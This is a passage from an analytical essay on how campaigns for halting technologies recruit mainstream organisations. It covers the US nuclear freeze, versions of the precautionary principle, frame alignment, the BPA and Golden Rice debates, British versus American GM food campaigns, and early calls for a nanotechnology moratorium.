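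Competition between peace groups may not have caused the campaign's decline. Kleidman compared the freeze with the test ban campaign and an earlier campaign of 1936–37 to keep the United States out of war. All three started fast, had early successes, ran into political and organisational trouble and then declined quickly. They attracted volunteers partly by offering a goal that looked close and achievable. Someone who joined the freeze in 1982 expecting a quick victory had a good reason to leave in 1984, whether or not the peace groups were competing for donors.

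### How politicians took up the demand

In March 1982 Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy announced a freeze resolution in Congress. The resolution gave the campaign a national platform sooner than Forsberg had planned and also gave members of Congress a say in what the freeze would mean.

The White House also considered adopting the language of a freeze. Maar found a memo in which James Cicconi, an aide to Reagan's chief of staff, argued that the administration would not otherwise win over any significant part of the movement. Another official, Red Cavaney, thought it would be extremely difficult to neutralise the campaign completely and advised against mocking its supporters, whose beliefs might have deep moral roots. But that November Reagan publicly claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, although the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and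 CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it.

Congress seemed at first to support the campaign. In December 1982 it refused to fund immediate production of the MX, a missile that carried ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with the first successful revolt against a major weapons programme in American history, but noted that Congress had only delayed the funding.

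The House resolution of May 1983 shows how a demand can lose its content as it gains majority support. The resolution was non-binding, and before the final vote the House added an amendment that would end the freeze unless the two countries agreed on reductions within a set time. Less than three weeks later, on 24 May, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. As the House has 435 members, at least 82 of them must have voted for both the freeze and the missile, and they could tell supporters of either that they had voted for it.

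Meyer and Pam Solo, another sympathetic critic of the movement, argued that the campaign's staff had in effect handed its leadership to politicians. As Kleidman summarizes their argument, the staff did not lead enough after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984, so the freeze became an ordinary issue for Congress and volunteers drifted away. Volunteers knock on doors because nobody in power seems to be dealing with the danger. If a congressman says he is dealing with it, canvassing seems less urgent, even if his resolution does not stop any missiles.

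Maar largely agrees that politicians used the freeze to win votes and weakened it, but he gives more weight to President Reagan's role. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to protect the country from missiles, which allowed him to promise safety from nuclear war without stopping the arms race. On this view, the campaign's popularity hurt it because both parties had a reason to offer voters some version of what it wanted.

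A simpler explanation for the campaign's decline is that it lost. The Senate rejected the freeze, and in 1984 Reagan was re-elected by a landslide over a Democratic Party that had put it in its platform. Polls had found an average of 72 per cent of Americans in favour, but many of them clearly did not choose a president on that basis. Between May 1983 and November 1984 the campaign received partial concessions, suffered outright defeats and got less media coverage, so we cannot tell from the timing of its decline which did the most damage. The MX vote is good evidence that politicians took the substance out of the demand, but weaker evidence that people stopped campaigning for that reason.

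By 1987 the organisation had merged with SANE. The combined group later took the name Peace Action.

### Did it change policy anyway?

Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded despite its decline, and his best evidence is the change in what Reagan said. In April 1982, soon after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told protesters that he was with them. In White House memos from the same spring, officials worried about the movement and discussed how to respond, so the campaign probably contributed to the change.

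The evidence that the campaign influenced negotiations is less direct. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner takes this as a response to protests in the United States and Western Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met leaders of the freeze and other disarmament campaigns and stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a time. He also said that his thinking had absorbed the conclusions of antiwar organisations, but he was speaking to an American newspaper and had an obvious interest in pleasing the Western peace movement.

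Some of the most important steps came too early for the American campaign to have caused them. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that concern in West Germany and other European countries led his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, to seek arms talks. In May 1981, ten months before the Vermont town meetings, Reagan committed to negotiating over missiles in Europe. That November he proposed that neither side should have medium-range missiles there. Most observers at the time thought he had chosen terms that the Soviet Union would refuse, but those terms became the basis of a treaty in 1987. European protesters have a stronger claim than the freeze campaign to have started those talks.

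In a competing account, Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to give in. According to an essay on ZNetwork, George Bush claimed that the Cold War would still be going on if the government had listened to the "nuclear freezers". Bush had as much motive to credit the build-up as Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the protesters, had to credit them. When Wittner presented his argument at the Wilson Center, a retired arms negotiator and another historian broadly agreed with it but disputed some important points.

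By the early 1990s the superpowers had cut their arsenals and stopped testing, but they never signed the comprehensive freeze that Forsberg had proposed. Wittner therefore overstates the campaign's success when he writes that it had secured its objectives by then. According to a retrospective published by the Foreign Policy Association, the two countries cut short-range nuclear weapons by roughly 90 per cent. The retrospective also argues that Reagan's embrace of disarmament weakened the movement, and that people forgot the original aim of ending production.

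These two judgements are compatible, because officials changed their language and returned to negotiations partly to calm the public, and calming the public weakened the campaign that had pushed them to do so. Meyer, who argued that politicians stripped the demand of its substance, also credits the movement with helping to restore arms control. He suggests judging movements by whether policy moved in their direction, since they nearly always ask for more than they get. By that standard the freeze campaign probably had some success, most clearly in 1982 and 1983. Its contribution to the later treaties is much harder to establish, because Gorbachev, European protest and the cost of the arms race also pushed towards arms control.

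### A danger that opponents accepted

The risk of nuclear war is diffuse, but nuclear weapons had already killed people when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and survivors could describe what happened. People in Vermont therefore did not need a scientific briefing to know that a nuclear bomb would kill people.

Opponents of the freeze accepted that nuclear weapons were dangerous. A Heritage Foundation writer who attacked the proposal called it a false answer to the "very real problems of nuclear weapons". People disagreed about how likely war was, which side was ahead militarily, and whether a freeze would make war less likely. A church that endorsed the freeze could therefore have misjudged the military balance and still been right that the weapons were dangerous.

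When experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous at all, an organisation has to take a side before it can consider supporting a halt. If it sides with the campaigners and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it has no equivalent of Hiroshima to cite in its defence. Campaigners will therefore probably recruit organisations more slowly than the freeze did, even if their demand is equally simple.

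Nuclear weapons were also easier to negotiate over than many technologies. Two governments owned almost all of them, and each could monitor much of the other's testing and deployment. Workers in defence factories depended on the weapons for their wages, but most people did not buy them or use them at work. Halting a commercial product used by millions would affect far more of a union's or consumer body's members, some of whom would have to give up something they liked.

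## How precautionary framing helps recruitment and where it fails

Precautionary framing is the argument that uncertainty about serious harm is itself a reason to hold back a technology until somebody has shown that it is safe. Unlike the nuclear freeze campaigners, who never had to persuade a church that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, campaigners against a new crop or chemical usually have to convince groups of the danger, often before the evidence exists.

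Legal writers often trace the idea to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in West German environmental law of the 1970s. Governments then wrote versions of it into international agreements. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), ministers from North Sea countries accepted in 1987 that they might have to limit discharges of the most dangerous substances before scientists had clearly established a causal link. Three years later they agreed to act on some substances even without scientific evidence proving the link.

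### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at the UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a modest commitment, because a government can still refuse to act on grounds of cost, and the principle does not specify who has to produce the evidence.

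A much stronger version came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The 32 participants agreed that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat does not have to be serious. They wanted the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network, the American organisation that convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

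The European Commission published its own version of the precautionary principle in February 2000, while approvals of GM crops were halted in Europe. It wanted to prevent governments from using the principle as disguised protectionism, so it set detailed conditions. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle applies only if that evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

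| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | European Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A possible harm that scientists have evaluated but cannot determine with enough certainty |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity | On the producer where products need prior approval, such as drugs and pesticides; otherwise case by case |
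| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after looking at all the alternatives | Anything from funding research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection and open to review |

Suppose a laboratory finds that a chemical in floor polish affects the fertility of mice. Under the Rio principle, a government could reasonably reply that the damage is not environmental, or that replacing the polish would cost too much. Under the Wingspread statement, the manufacturer would have to show that the polish was harmless. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials would order an evaluation and might then fund more research, publicize the findings or restrict the chemical. They could also do nothing, which the Commission accepted as a legitimate response.

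The Commission gave campaigners several useful concessions. It wrote that officials should take account of minority scientific views held by reputable scientists, and that public health should outweigh economic considerations. It also treated precautionary measures as provisional, but tied their end to the progress of research instead of a date. The British campaign for a five-year freeze on GM crops ran into trouble in 2004, when the five years ended and most of its questions were still unanswered.

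The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a large network of environmental groups, had asked the Commission about a week earlier not to let financial concerns limit the principle, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). But the Commission kept an examination of costs and benefits among its conditions, though it allowed for non-financial ones.

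Campaigners can mix these versions. In February 2001 the board of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, adopted a two-sentence policy, published as *We support the precautionary principle* (2001). One sentence puts the burden of proof on the proponent, as at Wingspread. The other is close to Rio Principle 15 but leaves out "cost-effective". The policy is much stricter than what governments agreed in 1992, although a member who had heard of the Rio principle might not notice. An organisation that announces its support for "the precautionary principle" may therefore have committed itself to very little or to a great deal.

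### Why it suits organisations that have no scientists

A union's executive committee cannot judge whether a chemical causes cancer, but it can find out fairly easily whether scientists have settled the question. To support a precautionary argument, it only has to accept that they have not. The members of the Five Year Freeze relied on this when they called commercial planting "premature". If later research shows that the product was safe, the committee can still say it was right about the state of knowledge at the time, which limits the damage to its reputation.

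Most of the people at Wingspread were academics or worked for environmental groups, but they also included Andrew King of the United Steelworkers' Canadian office, the farmer Frederick Kirschenmann and Ted Schettler of Physicians for Social Responsibility. After three days of discussion, people from quite different occupations accepted one statement about uncertainty, though their agreement did not commit any other steelworkers or doctors.

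The statement was also easy to pass on. An activist newsletter, available as IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, divided it into four parts, beginning with a duty to act early to prevent harm. The rest of the statement supplies the other three: the proponent bears the burden of proof, people should consider all the alternatives, and those affected should have a say. The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, a regional conservation group, carried the same four-part version, which its readers could follow without knowing any toxicology.

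The Science and Environmental Health Network says it helped turn the precautionary principle from an idea virtually unknown in the United States into a national phenomenon within six years. One of its examples is San Francisco, whose Board of Supervisors adopted the principle in June 2003. But the organisation was describing its own success, and a city can adopt the principle even if few churches or unions asked for it.

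Precaution also gives an organisation something positive to ask for. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) uses its title term for research that civil society groups think worthwhile but that nobody has funded or finished. An organisation that dislikes the idea of a ban may be comfortable asking for the missing studies, with a moratorium while scientists carry them out. A professional body can support this request without taking sides against its own scientific members.

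The burden of proof matters most to consumer bodies. The official summary of the Commission's guidelines, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, states that in most cases European consumers and their associations have to demonstrate that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. An appendix to environmental justice documents from California's environmental agency, CalEPA (2003), criticises the usual arrangement for treating dangerous activities as "innocent until proven guilty". A rule that makes the manufacturer pay for the research would considerably help a consumer association with a small laboratory budget, whatever the research found.

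Moving the burden of proof does not settle how much proof is enough. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 people who use a product and none of them falls ill. By a standard statistical rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If everybody in a country of 60 million used the product, a risk that high would mean 60,000 illnesses. To rule out a risk above one in a million, the researchers would have to follow 3 million people, and they would still miss any illness that appears only after the study ends.

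A developer can never prove that a product is harmless, only that any harm is probably below a certain level. A campaign that demands proof of safety without naming the level in effect asks for a permanent ban, and opponents will quickly point this out. Barbara Gill of the Women's Institutes protected her organisation from that criticism by insisting that her members were not asking for 100 per cent certainty. But naming a level can split a coalition, which is why the Freeze avoided making its members choose between a contamination limit of 0.1 per cent and zero.

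### Connecting precaution to an organisation's existing work

An organisation can agree with a precautionary argument and still decide that the issue is outside its remit. Campaigners therefore try to fit their frame to the one potential recruits already use. In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues called this frame alignment and distinguished four ways of doing it: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation. They drew on their studies of peace activists, neighbourhood groups and two religious movements.

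Frame bridging connects people who already hold compatible views but have no organisational link. Because these people's beliefs did not have to change, activists in the 1986 account mainly had to find them and tell them about the campaign, for example by writing to the members of a similar group.

A campaigner has more to do when recruiting an established organisation. She first has to find a policy the organisation already has, such as a union's rule that employers should test substances before staff handle them, and show that the new technology falls under it. If the union represents school cleaners, she might start with the floor polish and the mouse study. She then needs a bridge builder to explain the connection to the executive. Finally, she has to propose something the organisation knows how to do, such as passing a motion that asks employers to use a different polish until the research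 is finished.

Precautionary framing helps campaigns recruit organisations because so many already practise precaution. Unions demand safety tests at work, and consumer bodies want manufacturers to test toys before selling them. The Women's Institutes had asked for delays to food irradiation and a milk hormone long before they discussed GM crops. A campaigner can present each request as another application of a rule the members like.

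Bridging is easy because the organisation does not have to change its mind about anything, but for the same reason the organisation may care only about the part of the issue that touches its existing work. A union that joined to protect school cleaners has little reason to stay once the schools have switched to another polish, even if households still use the old one. Bridging can therefore bring in many members who are only weakly committed to the campaign.

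Amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. A chemical that might slightly affect everyone becomes more urgent when campaigners talk about babies, because few people think it is right to experiment on them. The Local Government Association reasoned similarly when it advised councils to be careful on behalf of schoolchildren and elderly people in care homes.

In frame extension, a campaign widens its aims to include the concerns of possible allies, as American nuclear freeze campaigners did by adding money for human needs. This may put off supporters who wanted only the original aim.

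In transformation, people come to see an issue in a new way. Farmers who regard a weedkiller as a labour-saving tool would have to come to see it as a danger to their families. Snow and his colleagues associated this kind of change with religious conversion, among other things. Campaigns should rarely expect it from a large organisation, whose leaders would have to persuade thousands of members to give up an opinion that suits them.

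These categories are better for describing a campaign than for predicting whether it will succeed. Benford (1997), one of the four researchers, lists grievances, blame, participation, public support and the choice of tactics among the topics the framing approach covers. With a concept that broad, anyone looking back at a successful campaign can find a frame that seems to explain its success. To know whether the frame made the difference, we would also need to compare campaigns that used similar language and recruited nobody.

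### The campaign against bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A, or BPA, to make hard, clear plastic and the linings of food tins, so most people in industrialised countries have some in their bodies. Laboratory studies of doses below the official safety limit have reported links with breast and prostate cancer and with changes in the brain and behaviour. But nobody could identify a particular person made ill by BPA in food, so BPA was a good example of a diffuse technology risk.

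The concern began in 1991, when a small group of scientists met at Wingspread, the centre that later held the conference on precaution. They proposed that some chemicals, which they called endocrine disruptors, interfere with hormones. US federal law covered these chemicals by 1996, although most scientists in the debate still disputed that endocrine disruptors existed. Abboud's dissertation on this history attributes the speed to a small number of scientist-activists. If that is right, a warning can lead to a change in the law before many organisations have joined the campaign.

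Amy Lubitow's *Collaborative frame construction in social movement campaigns* (2013) examines the later campaign against BPA. As the title indicates, scientists and activists worked out the frame together, rather than scientists supplying facts for activists to put into plain words. Working together is harder because each side can object. Careful scientists will not endorse a claim that baby bottles cause cancer, and parents will not protest over a graph of hormone levels in mice. Both could accept a precautionary statement, for instance that the animal studies are worrying enough to justify taking BPA out of baby bottles while research continues.

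BPA also fitted the existing work of some health organisations. The Breast Cancer Fund, an American charity, was already concerned with the environmental causes of breast cancer. In September 2011 it published a report that targeted Campbell's, the soup company, and within months news emerged that Campbell's would phase out BPA in its tins. An angry opinion piece in The Washington Times (2012) argued that activists had bullied a company that still believed its packaging was safe. That account is hostile, but it helps explain why the tactic worked. Campbell's could agree to change its tins without accepting that BPA was dangerous, because it only had to decide that arguing with its customers would cost more.

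In April 2008 Canada moved to classify BPA as toxic. In 2012 American regulators withdrew permission for BPA in baby bottles. The chemical industry's trade association had requested this, and said manufacturers had already stopped using BPA in the bottles.

The argument over BPA also showed a problem with putting the burden of proof on manufacturers. A producer that has to show its product is safe will usually pay for the studies, and campaigners may then refuse to believe them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Myths and Truths in the Debate Over BPA Regulation* accused plastics manufacturers of trying to avoid or obscure evidence of harm. It listed as myths the idea of a scientific consensus on safety and a claim about "Good Laboratory Practices", the official code that industry studies generally follow. A campaign that wants to move the burden of proof would do well to ask for independent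 researchers and public data too, or it may end up rejecting the evidence it demanded.

Experts still disagree about whether the campaign was right. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily limit for BPA by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment rejected the calculation and proposed 200 nanograms, which is 1,000 times the new limit but still a twentieth of the old one. The European Union has since banned BPA in most materials that touch food. Yet Quillette's *The BPA Panic and the Distortion of Science* (2025) calls the concern a panic that recycles old misinformation.

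An organisation that joined the campaign in 2008 can therefore claim support from a major regulator, but critics can still call it gullible. Ohayon (2024), in *Persistent chemicals, persistent activism*, examines PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and concludes that whether environmental health activism emerges and succeeds depends partly on how scientific evidence and public demands for particular kinds of research affect one another. A well-framed campaign can still stall because the studies it needs do not exist.

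The BPA case is weaker evidence about recruiting mainstream groups, because a cancer charity already concerned with chemicals in the environment needed much less persuading than a church or a teachers' union.

### Whether precautions reassure people or frighten them

Precautions may worry the public, even though officials often take them in the hope of calming it. Two German researchers, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz, found evidence of this in experiments published in 2005. Participants read short texts about the possible health risk from the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones and their masts, and some of the texts also described precautionary measures. Mentioning precautions could make people more worried about the fields and reduce their trust in the protection of public health.

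This reaction is reasonable. If a council says that the mast on the library is safe but that it will keep masts away from schools, a parent may well ask why schools need the precaution. People assume that officials know something about the risk, so they treat the precaution as evidence of danger.

Later research made the effect look smaller and less reliable. Wiedemann and colleagues ran a larger experiment in nine countries, published in 2013, comparing texts without precautionary information with texts that described different kinds of precautions. The effects were generally weak and varied by country, and the prediction that such information raises fear got only partial support. The researchers also found no support for the common assumption that telling people about precautions reassures them.

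These experiments tested individuals rather than organisations. The participants had no colleagues to consult, no members to answer to and nothing to join. The texts also described measures already taken, whereas campaigners usually complain that the authorities have taken none. The experiments therefore do not show whether a union is more or less likely to sign a precautionary demand.

These effects matter more after an organisation joins. A campaign may be pleased if its message makes people more anxious, but a doctors' association has to answer those people and may not want to frighten them over something that could turn out to be harmless. A loss of trust in officials could also hurt an organisation that depends on working with them. The measured effects are small, so this probably decides few cases, but it is a sensible reason for such bodies to insist on writing their own statements.

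### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts modest versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and other works, he objects to strong versions that would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence. Restrictions carry risks too. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may switch to a more poisonous one, or food may become more expensive and poor families may eat worse. Since both the pesticide and the ban pose possible risks, the strong principle would rule out both if applied consistently.

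Many manufacturers, for example, replaced BPA with a close relative, bisphenol S, and later laboratory studies found that it affects hormones too. The Wingspread participants had partly anticipated this problem by asking decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing. But comparing alternatives means weighing one uncertain risk against another, which is the kind of risk assessment they had blamed for favouring new products.

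Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay attention to dangers that are new or easy to picture, and tend to think of nature as benign. Organisations are likely to be similarly selective. A consumer body will notice the risk to people who eat tinned food, while a union at the canning factory will notice the risk to jobs, and each can call its position cautious.

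The usual reply is to limit the principle to the worst cases. Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and he thinks it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must have little reliable information about probabilities, care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and face a possible outcome they could not accept. The threat must also be realistic, since otherwise any imaginary disaster would justify a ban.

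A simple calculation shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a new crop would bring £10 million a year for 20 years, and there is a probability p that it will do permanent damage worth £1 billion. A five-year study would reveal whether it will. In millions of pounds, and ignoring interest:

value of planting now = 200 − 1,000p

value of waiting for the study = 150 × (1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent, planting now is worth £100 million and waiting is worth £135 million. Waiting is better whenever p is above about 6 per cent. If farmers could give up the crop after five years and repair all the damage for £100 million, waiting would be better only if p were above 50 per cent.

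Limiting the principle this way answers Sunstein fairly well, but it removes much of what attracted non-expert organisations. They can no longer just point to scientific uncertainty. They have to believe that a catastrophe is realistically possible or that the damage would be permanent, and for that they again have to rely on an expert. Some also have to consider whether the halt could itself cause a catastrophe.

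### Golden Rice and the people who might lose by waiting

In the calculation above, waiting costs £50 million in lost harvests if the crop turns out to be safe. Critics of precaution argue that people sometimes die because of the delay. Their favourite example is Golden Rice, which scientists genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hope it will prevent blindness and death among children in poor countries who eat little but rice.

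In 2016, 107 Nobel laureates accused Greenpeace of emotional and dogmatic campaigning and asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that Golden Rice was an overhyped and costly failure, and that the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing it, admitted that nobody had proved it could correct vitamin A deficiency. Greenpeace recommended varied diets, fairer access to food and ecological farming. Helliwell, Hartley and Pearce use the exchange in *NGO perspectives on the social and ethical dimensions of plant genome-editing* to show how polarised the debate had become.

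The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. Their estimate holds only if the rice was ready to plant and would have worked. But the original version of 2000 contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. An improved version in 2005 contained up to 37, and breeders then had trouble matching the yields of ordinary varieties. Greenpeace therefore cannot be responsible for all of the delay.

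But Greenpeace's reply is also incomplete. A lack of proof that a crop helps children is a reason to run more trials, not to stop the crop, and a government can promote both varied diets and Golden Rice. To justify a halt, opponents need to identify a plausible harm comparable to blindness. Opposition has had some effect. Activists destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, and in April 2024 a Philippine appeal court revoked the government's 2021 approval, citing uncertainty about the crop's safety.

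The possible victims of delay are as hard to identify as the possible victims of the technology. Some children would go blind from vitamin A deficiency even with Golden Rice, so no doctor can say which blind children it would have saved. This makes it easy for a campaign to ignore the possible victims of delay and for its opponents to exaggerate their number.

The charge is particularly awkward for development charities, several of which had joined the British freeze, because they exist to help the people who might lose by waiting. It was much less awkward for a British consumer body, because supermarkets that stopped using GM soya in 1999 could use ordinary soya instead, and shoppers gave up almost nothing. Precautionary framing should therefore work best for recruitment when the product has an adequate substitute, and worst among organisations whose members or beneficiaries are waiting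 for the product.

### Precaution compared with injustice and consent

Another weakness of precautionary framing is that uncertainty rarely makes people angry. William Gamson argued in the 1990s that people act together when they feel moral indignation, and that they need somebody to blame. A company that takes control of farmers' seed, or sells food without telling people what is in it, is much easier to blame than a possible side effect that nobody intended.

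Helliwell and his colleagues found many arguments of the second kind in 2016. They held a focus group and interviews with people from 14 organisations in Britain and Europe that had a position on gene editing in plants. Participants worried that patents would give large companies more power over farmers. They thought the industry had chosen the word "editing" to make genetic engineering sound harmless. They also insisted that shoppers were entitled to refuse such food for any reason, including a religious or emotional one.

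This does not show that such organisations care more about power than about safety. The researchers deliberately separated social and ethical questions from scientific ones, so they were bound to hear more about social and ethical concerns. GM Freeze helped them choose and approach the organisations, all of which already worked on the subject, so the interviews are useful evidence of what committed campaigners think but not of what would persuade a trade union.

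They also found that some participants were more comfortable disputing the science than explaining their political objections. Regulators encourage this because they decide mainly on risk assessments and have little room for arguments about corporate power. An organisation may therefore join a campaign out of a sense of injustice and then spend years arguing about safety data. If the data favour the company, the organisation will have to either give up or admit that safety was never its main concern.

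Arguing from consent avoids that problem, because people can object to being experimented on even if they are not harmed. It also suits groups that defend consumers or civil rights. For food, the remedy is a label, as long as someone can check that the label is true. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out that an edited plant may carry no trace of the editing, so a laboratory test could not always distinguish it from a plant with an ordinary mutation. Labels also don't help with a risk that falls on everyone, because individuals cannot opt out. The public would have to consent collectively, and a campaign would have to say what would count as consent.

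Campaigns usually combine these arguments, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. The British freeze demanded more knowledge, legal liability and consumer choice, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for both scientific consensus and public support. Black churches committed far more to the civil rights movement than most members of the British coalition did to the campaign on GM crops, but the churches' congregations were already being harmed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the argument and how much from the harm.

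Researchers do not seem to have tested the same demand on similar organisations with different arguments. They could send half the branches of a large union a motion based on uncertainty and the other half a motion based on consent, then count how many branches passed it and how many of those acted on it. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect precaution to collect more signatures, because it requires so little agreement, and injustice to be better at persuading people to volunteer their time.

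## Why mainstream groups sometimes stay out

People have written about the British GM coalition and the American nuclear freeze largely because both grew quickly. Anyone who studies only campaigns like these will tend to credit whatever they had in common. If eight out of ten successful campaigns had a famous scientist on their side, but so did eight out of ten failed ones, that support would not explain why some succeeded.

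A campaign can stall because the technology's critics never agree on an explanation of the problem that outsiders can follow, or because no event draws wider attention to it. Established organisations may also see no connection to their own work. Even if they see one, campaigners may have nobody to pressure who could meet their demands.

### American shoppers and British supermarkets

The American campaign against GM food is the best comparison with the British one, because activists in the two countries shared many ideas. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, judged that the British movement effectively closed Britain's market to GM food in the late 1990s, while the American movement had a negligible impact.

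Their explanation concerns the food industry more than the activists. They drew on research into commodity chains, the series of companies a product passes through from seed firm to shop. Seed firms sell to farmers and have little to fear from shoppers, but supermarkets can quickly lose customers to competitors. Large supermarkets can also tell their suppliers what to leave out of products.

In Britain, a few chains sold most of the groceries, many under their own brands, so customers who distrusted an own-brand product would blame the shop. Once the supermarket Iceland had removed GM ingredients, its rivals had to consider whether keeping those ingredients would lose them customers. In the United States, many more companies shared grocery sales, and the big food manufacturers' brands mattered more.

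Suppose manufacturers will change their recipes only when chains with 60 per cent of grocery sales ask them to. If five chains have 15 per cent each, campaigners need to win over four. If no chain has more than 2 per cent, they need at least thirty, and each of the thirty can see that most of its competitors have done nothing. Campaigners therefore needed to know how many companies controlled the shops, and the number of shops is a poor guide to that. The United States had about 24,600 supermarkets and Britain about 6,500, which is fewer per person in America.

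Schurman (2004) called such conditions industry structures in an earlier article, *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, and considered them a primary reason the movement in Western Europe was so effective. These structures have economic, organisational and cultural features. The cultural features matter because a worried customer's letter costs a supermarket almost nothing, so it has an effect only if managers read it as a warning about sales. They are more likely to do so if they compete on quality rather than price.

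This is a better explanation of why companies changed than of why organisations joined. The two are connected, because an organisation with room for one more campaign will prefer one that might win. But the Townswomen's Guilds and Christian Aid joined the British freeze a month before Marks & Spencer removed the products from its shelves. Iceland was the only supermarket victory they could have noticed by then, so the big chains' response can't have attracted them.

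### Whether trust in regulators explains it better

Many people would explain this more simply by saying that British ministers had wrongly told the public that beef was safe. In *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, O'Brien compares protest in Britain and New Zealand and thinks the BSE crisis cast doubt on the British state's honesty and openness. American regulators in the 1990s had no comparable failure on their record.

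If trust made the difference, Americans should have been fairly unconcerned about GM food. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Resisting the Engineering of Life* (2001) claims instead that every recent opinion survey had found overwhelming scepticism. The institute was encouraging resistance to the technology, so it had an interest in finding the public on its side. Even if it was right, people can dislike the idea of a food and still assume that federal regulators have checked it.

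The United States had its own food scare in September 2000, when a coalition of campaign groups announced that taco shells on sale in supermarkets contained StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Kraft recalled the shells. This was at least as good a trigger event as the arrival of unlabelled soya in Europe, because the maize was not supposed to be in human food. It cost the industry a great deal of money but did not produce a mass movement. However, the scare was a weak test of what Americans would do if their regulators failed badly, because investigators never established that StarLink had made anyone ill, whereas people had died of the human disease linked to BSE.

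New Zealand is a better test because it had no BSE. Genetic engineering still drew some of the country's largest demonstrations in two decades. Widespread protest therefore does not require a disaster like BSE, although New Zealanders may have distrusted their government for other reasons.

People who make the popular version of the trust argument also say that Europeans care more about food. Schurman and Munro argued that neither food culture nor BSE explains where the movement began. Either could still have helped it spread.

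Timing may also have mattered. By 1999 about half of American soya came from GM seed, so a moratorium would have taken that seed away from farmers who had already chosen it. British farmers had never grown GM crops, so they had none to give up under the freeze.

The retail account is the most convincing explanation of what happened in the shops, because it identifies who made the decisions and why they might have chosen differently. Trust probably affected how many customers complained. But Britain had both concentrated supermarkets and BSE, and America had neither in the 1990s, so comparing the two countries cannot separate their effects.

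### Nanotechnology and the fear of another GM controversy

Nanotechnology involves making materials from particles measured in billionths of a metre, a size at which common substances can behave in unusual ways. Manufacturers put such particles into sunscreens and other consumer goods before anyone had done much research on their effects on the body.

The ETC Group, which had earlier popularised the name "Terminator" for sterile seeds, demanded a moratorium on nanotechnology at a UN summit in Johannesburg in August 2002. According to Invernizzi and Foladori's *Unions and NGOs positions on the risks and regulation of nanotechnology*, the group wanted to stop sales until scientists knew more about the risks, and research until laboratories had safety protocols. In 2003 Greenpeace asked only for a halt to releasing nanoparticles into the environment, and noted that the technology had many uses,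 some of them beneficial. Friends of the Earth Australia called for a wider halt in 2006.

Trade unions easily connected nanotechnology with their existing work. In 2004 the TUC compared the danger with asbestos and urged unions to prevent another tragedy. The International Union of Food Workers, with 365 member unions and 12 million workers, resolved that governments should keep nanotechnology out of food until it was shown to be safe. Invernizzi and Foladori report 15 union statements between 2004 and 2010.

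In July 2007, 44 organisations signed the *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials* of the International Center for Technology Assessment (ICTA), an American group that campaigns on new technologies. The principles included precaution, special regulations, labelling and liability for manufacturers. Five signatories were union bodies, including the AFL-CIO and the United Steelworkers. In Occupational Health & Safety's *International Coalition Calls for Strong Oversight of Nanotechnology* (2007), Bill Kojola of the AFL-CIO said his organisation signed because employers did not have to measure exposure, train workers or control the hazard.

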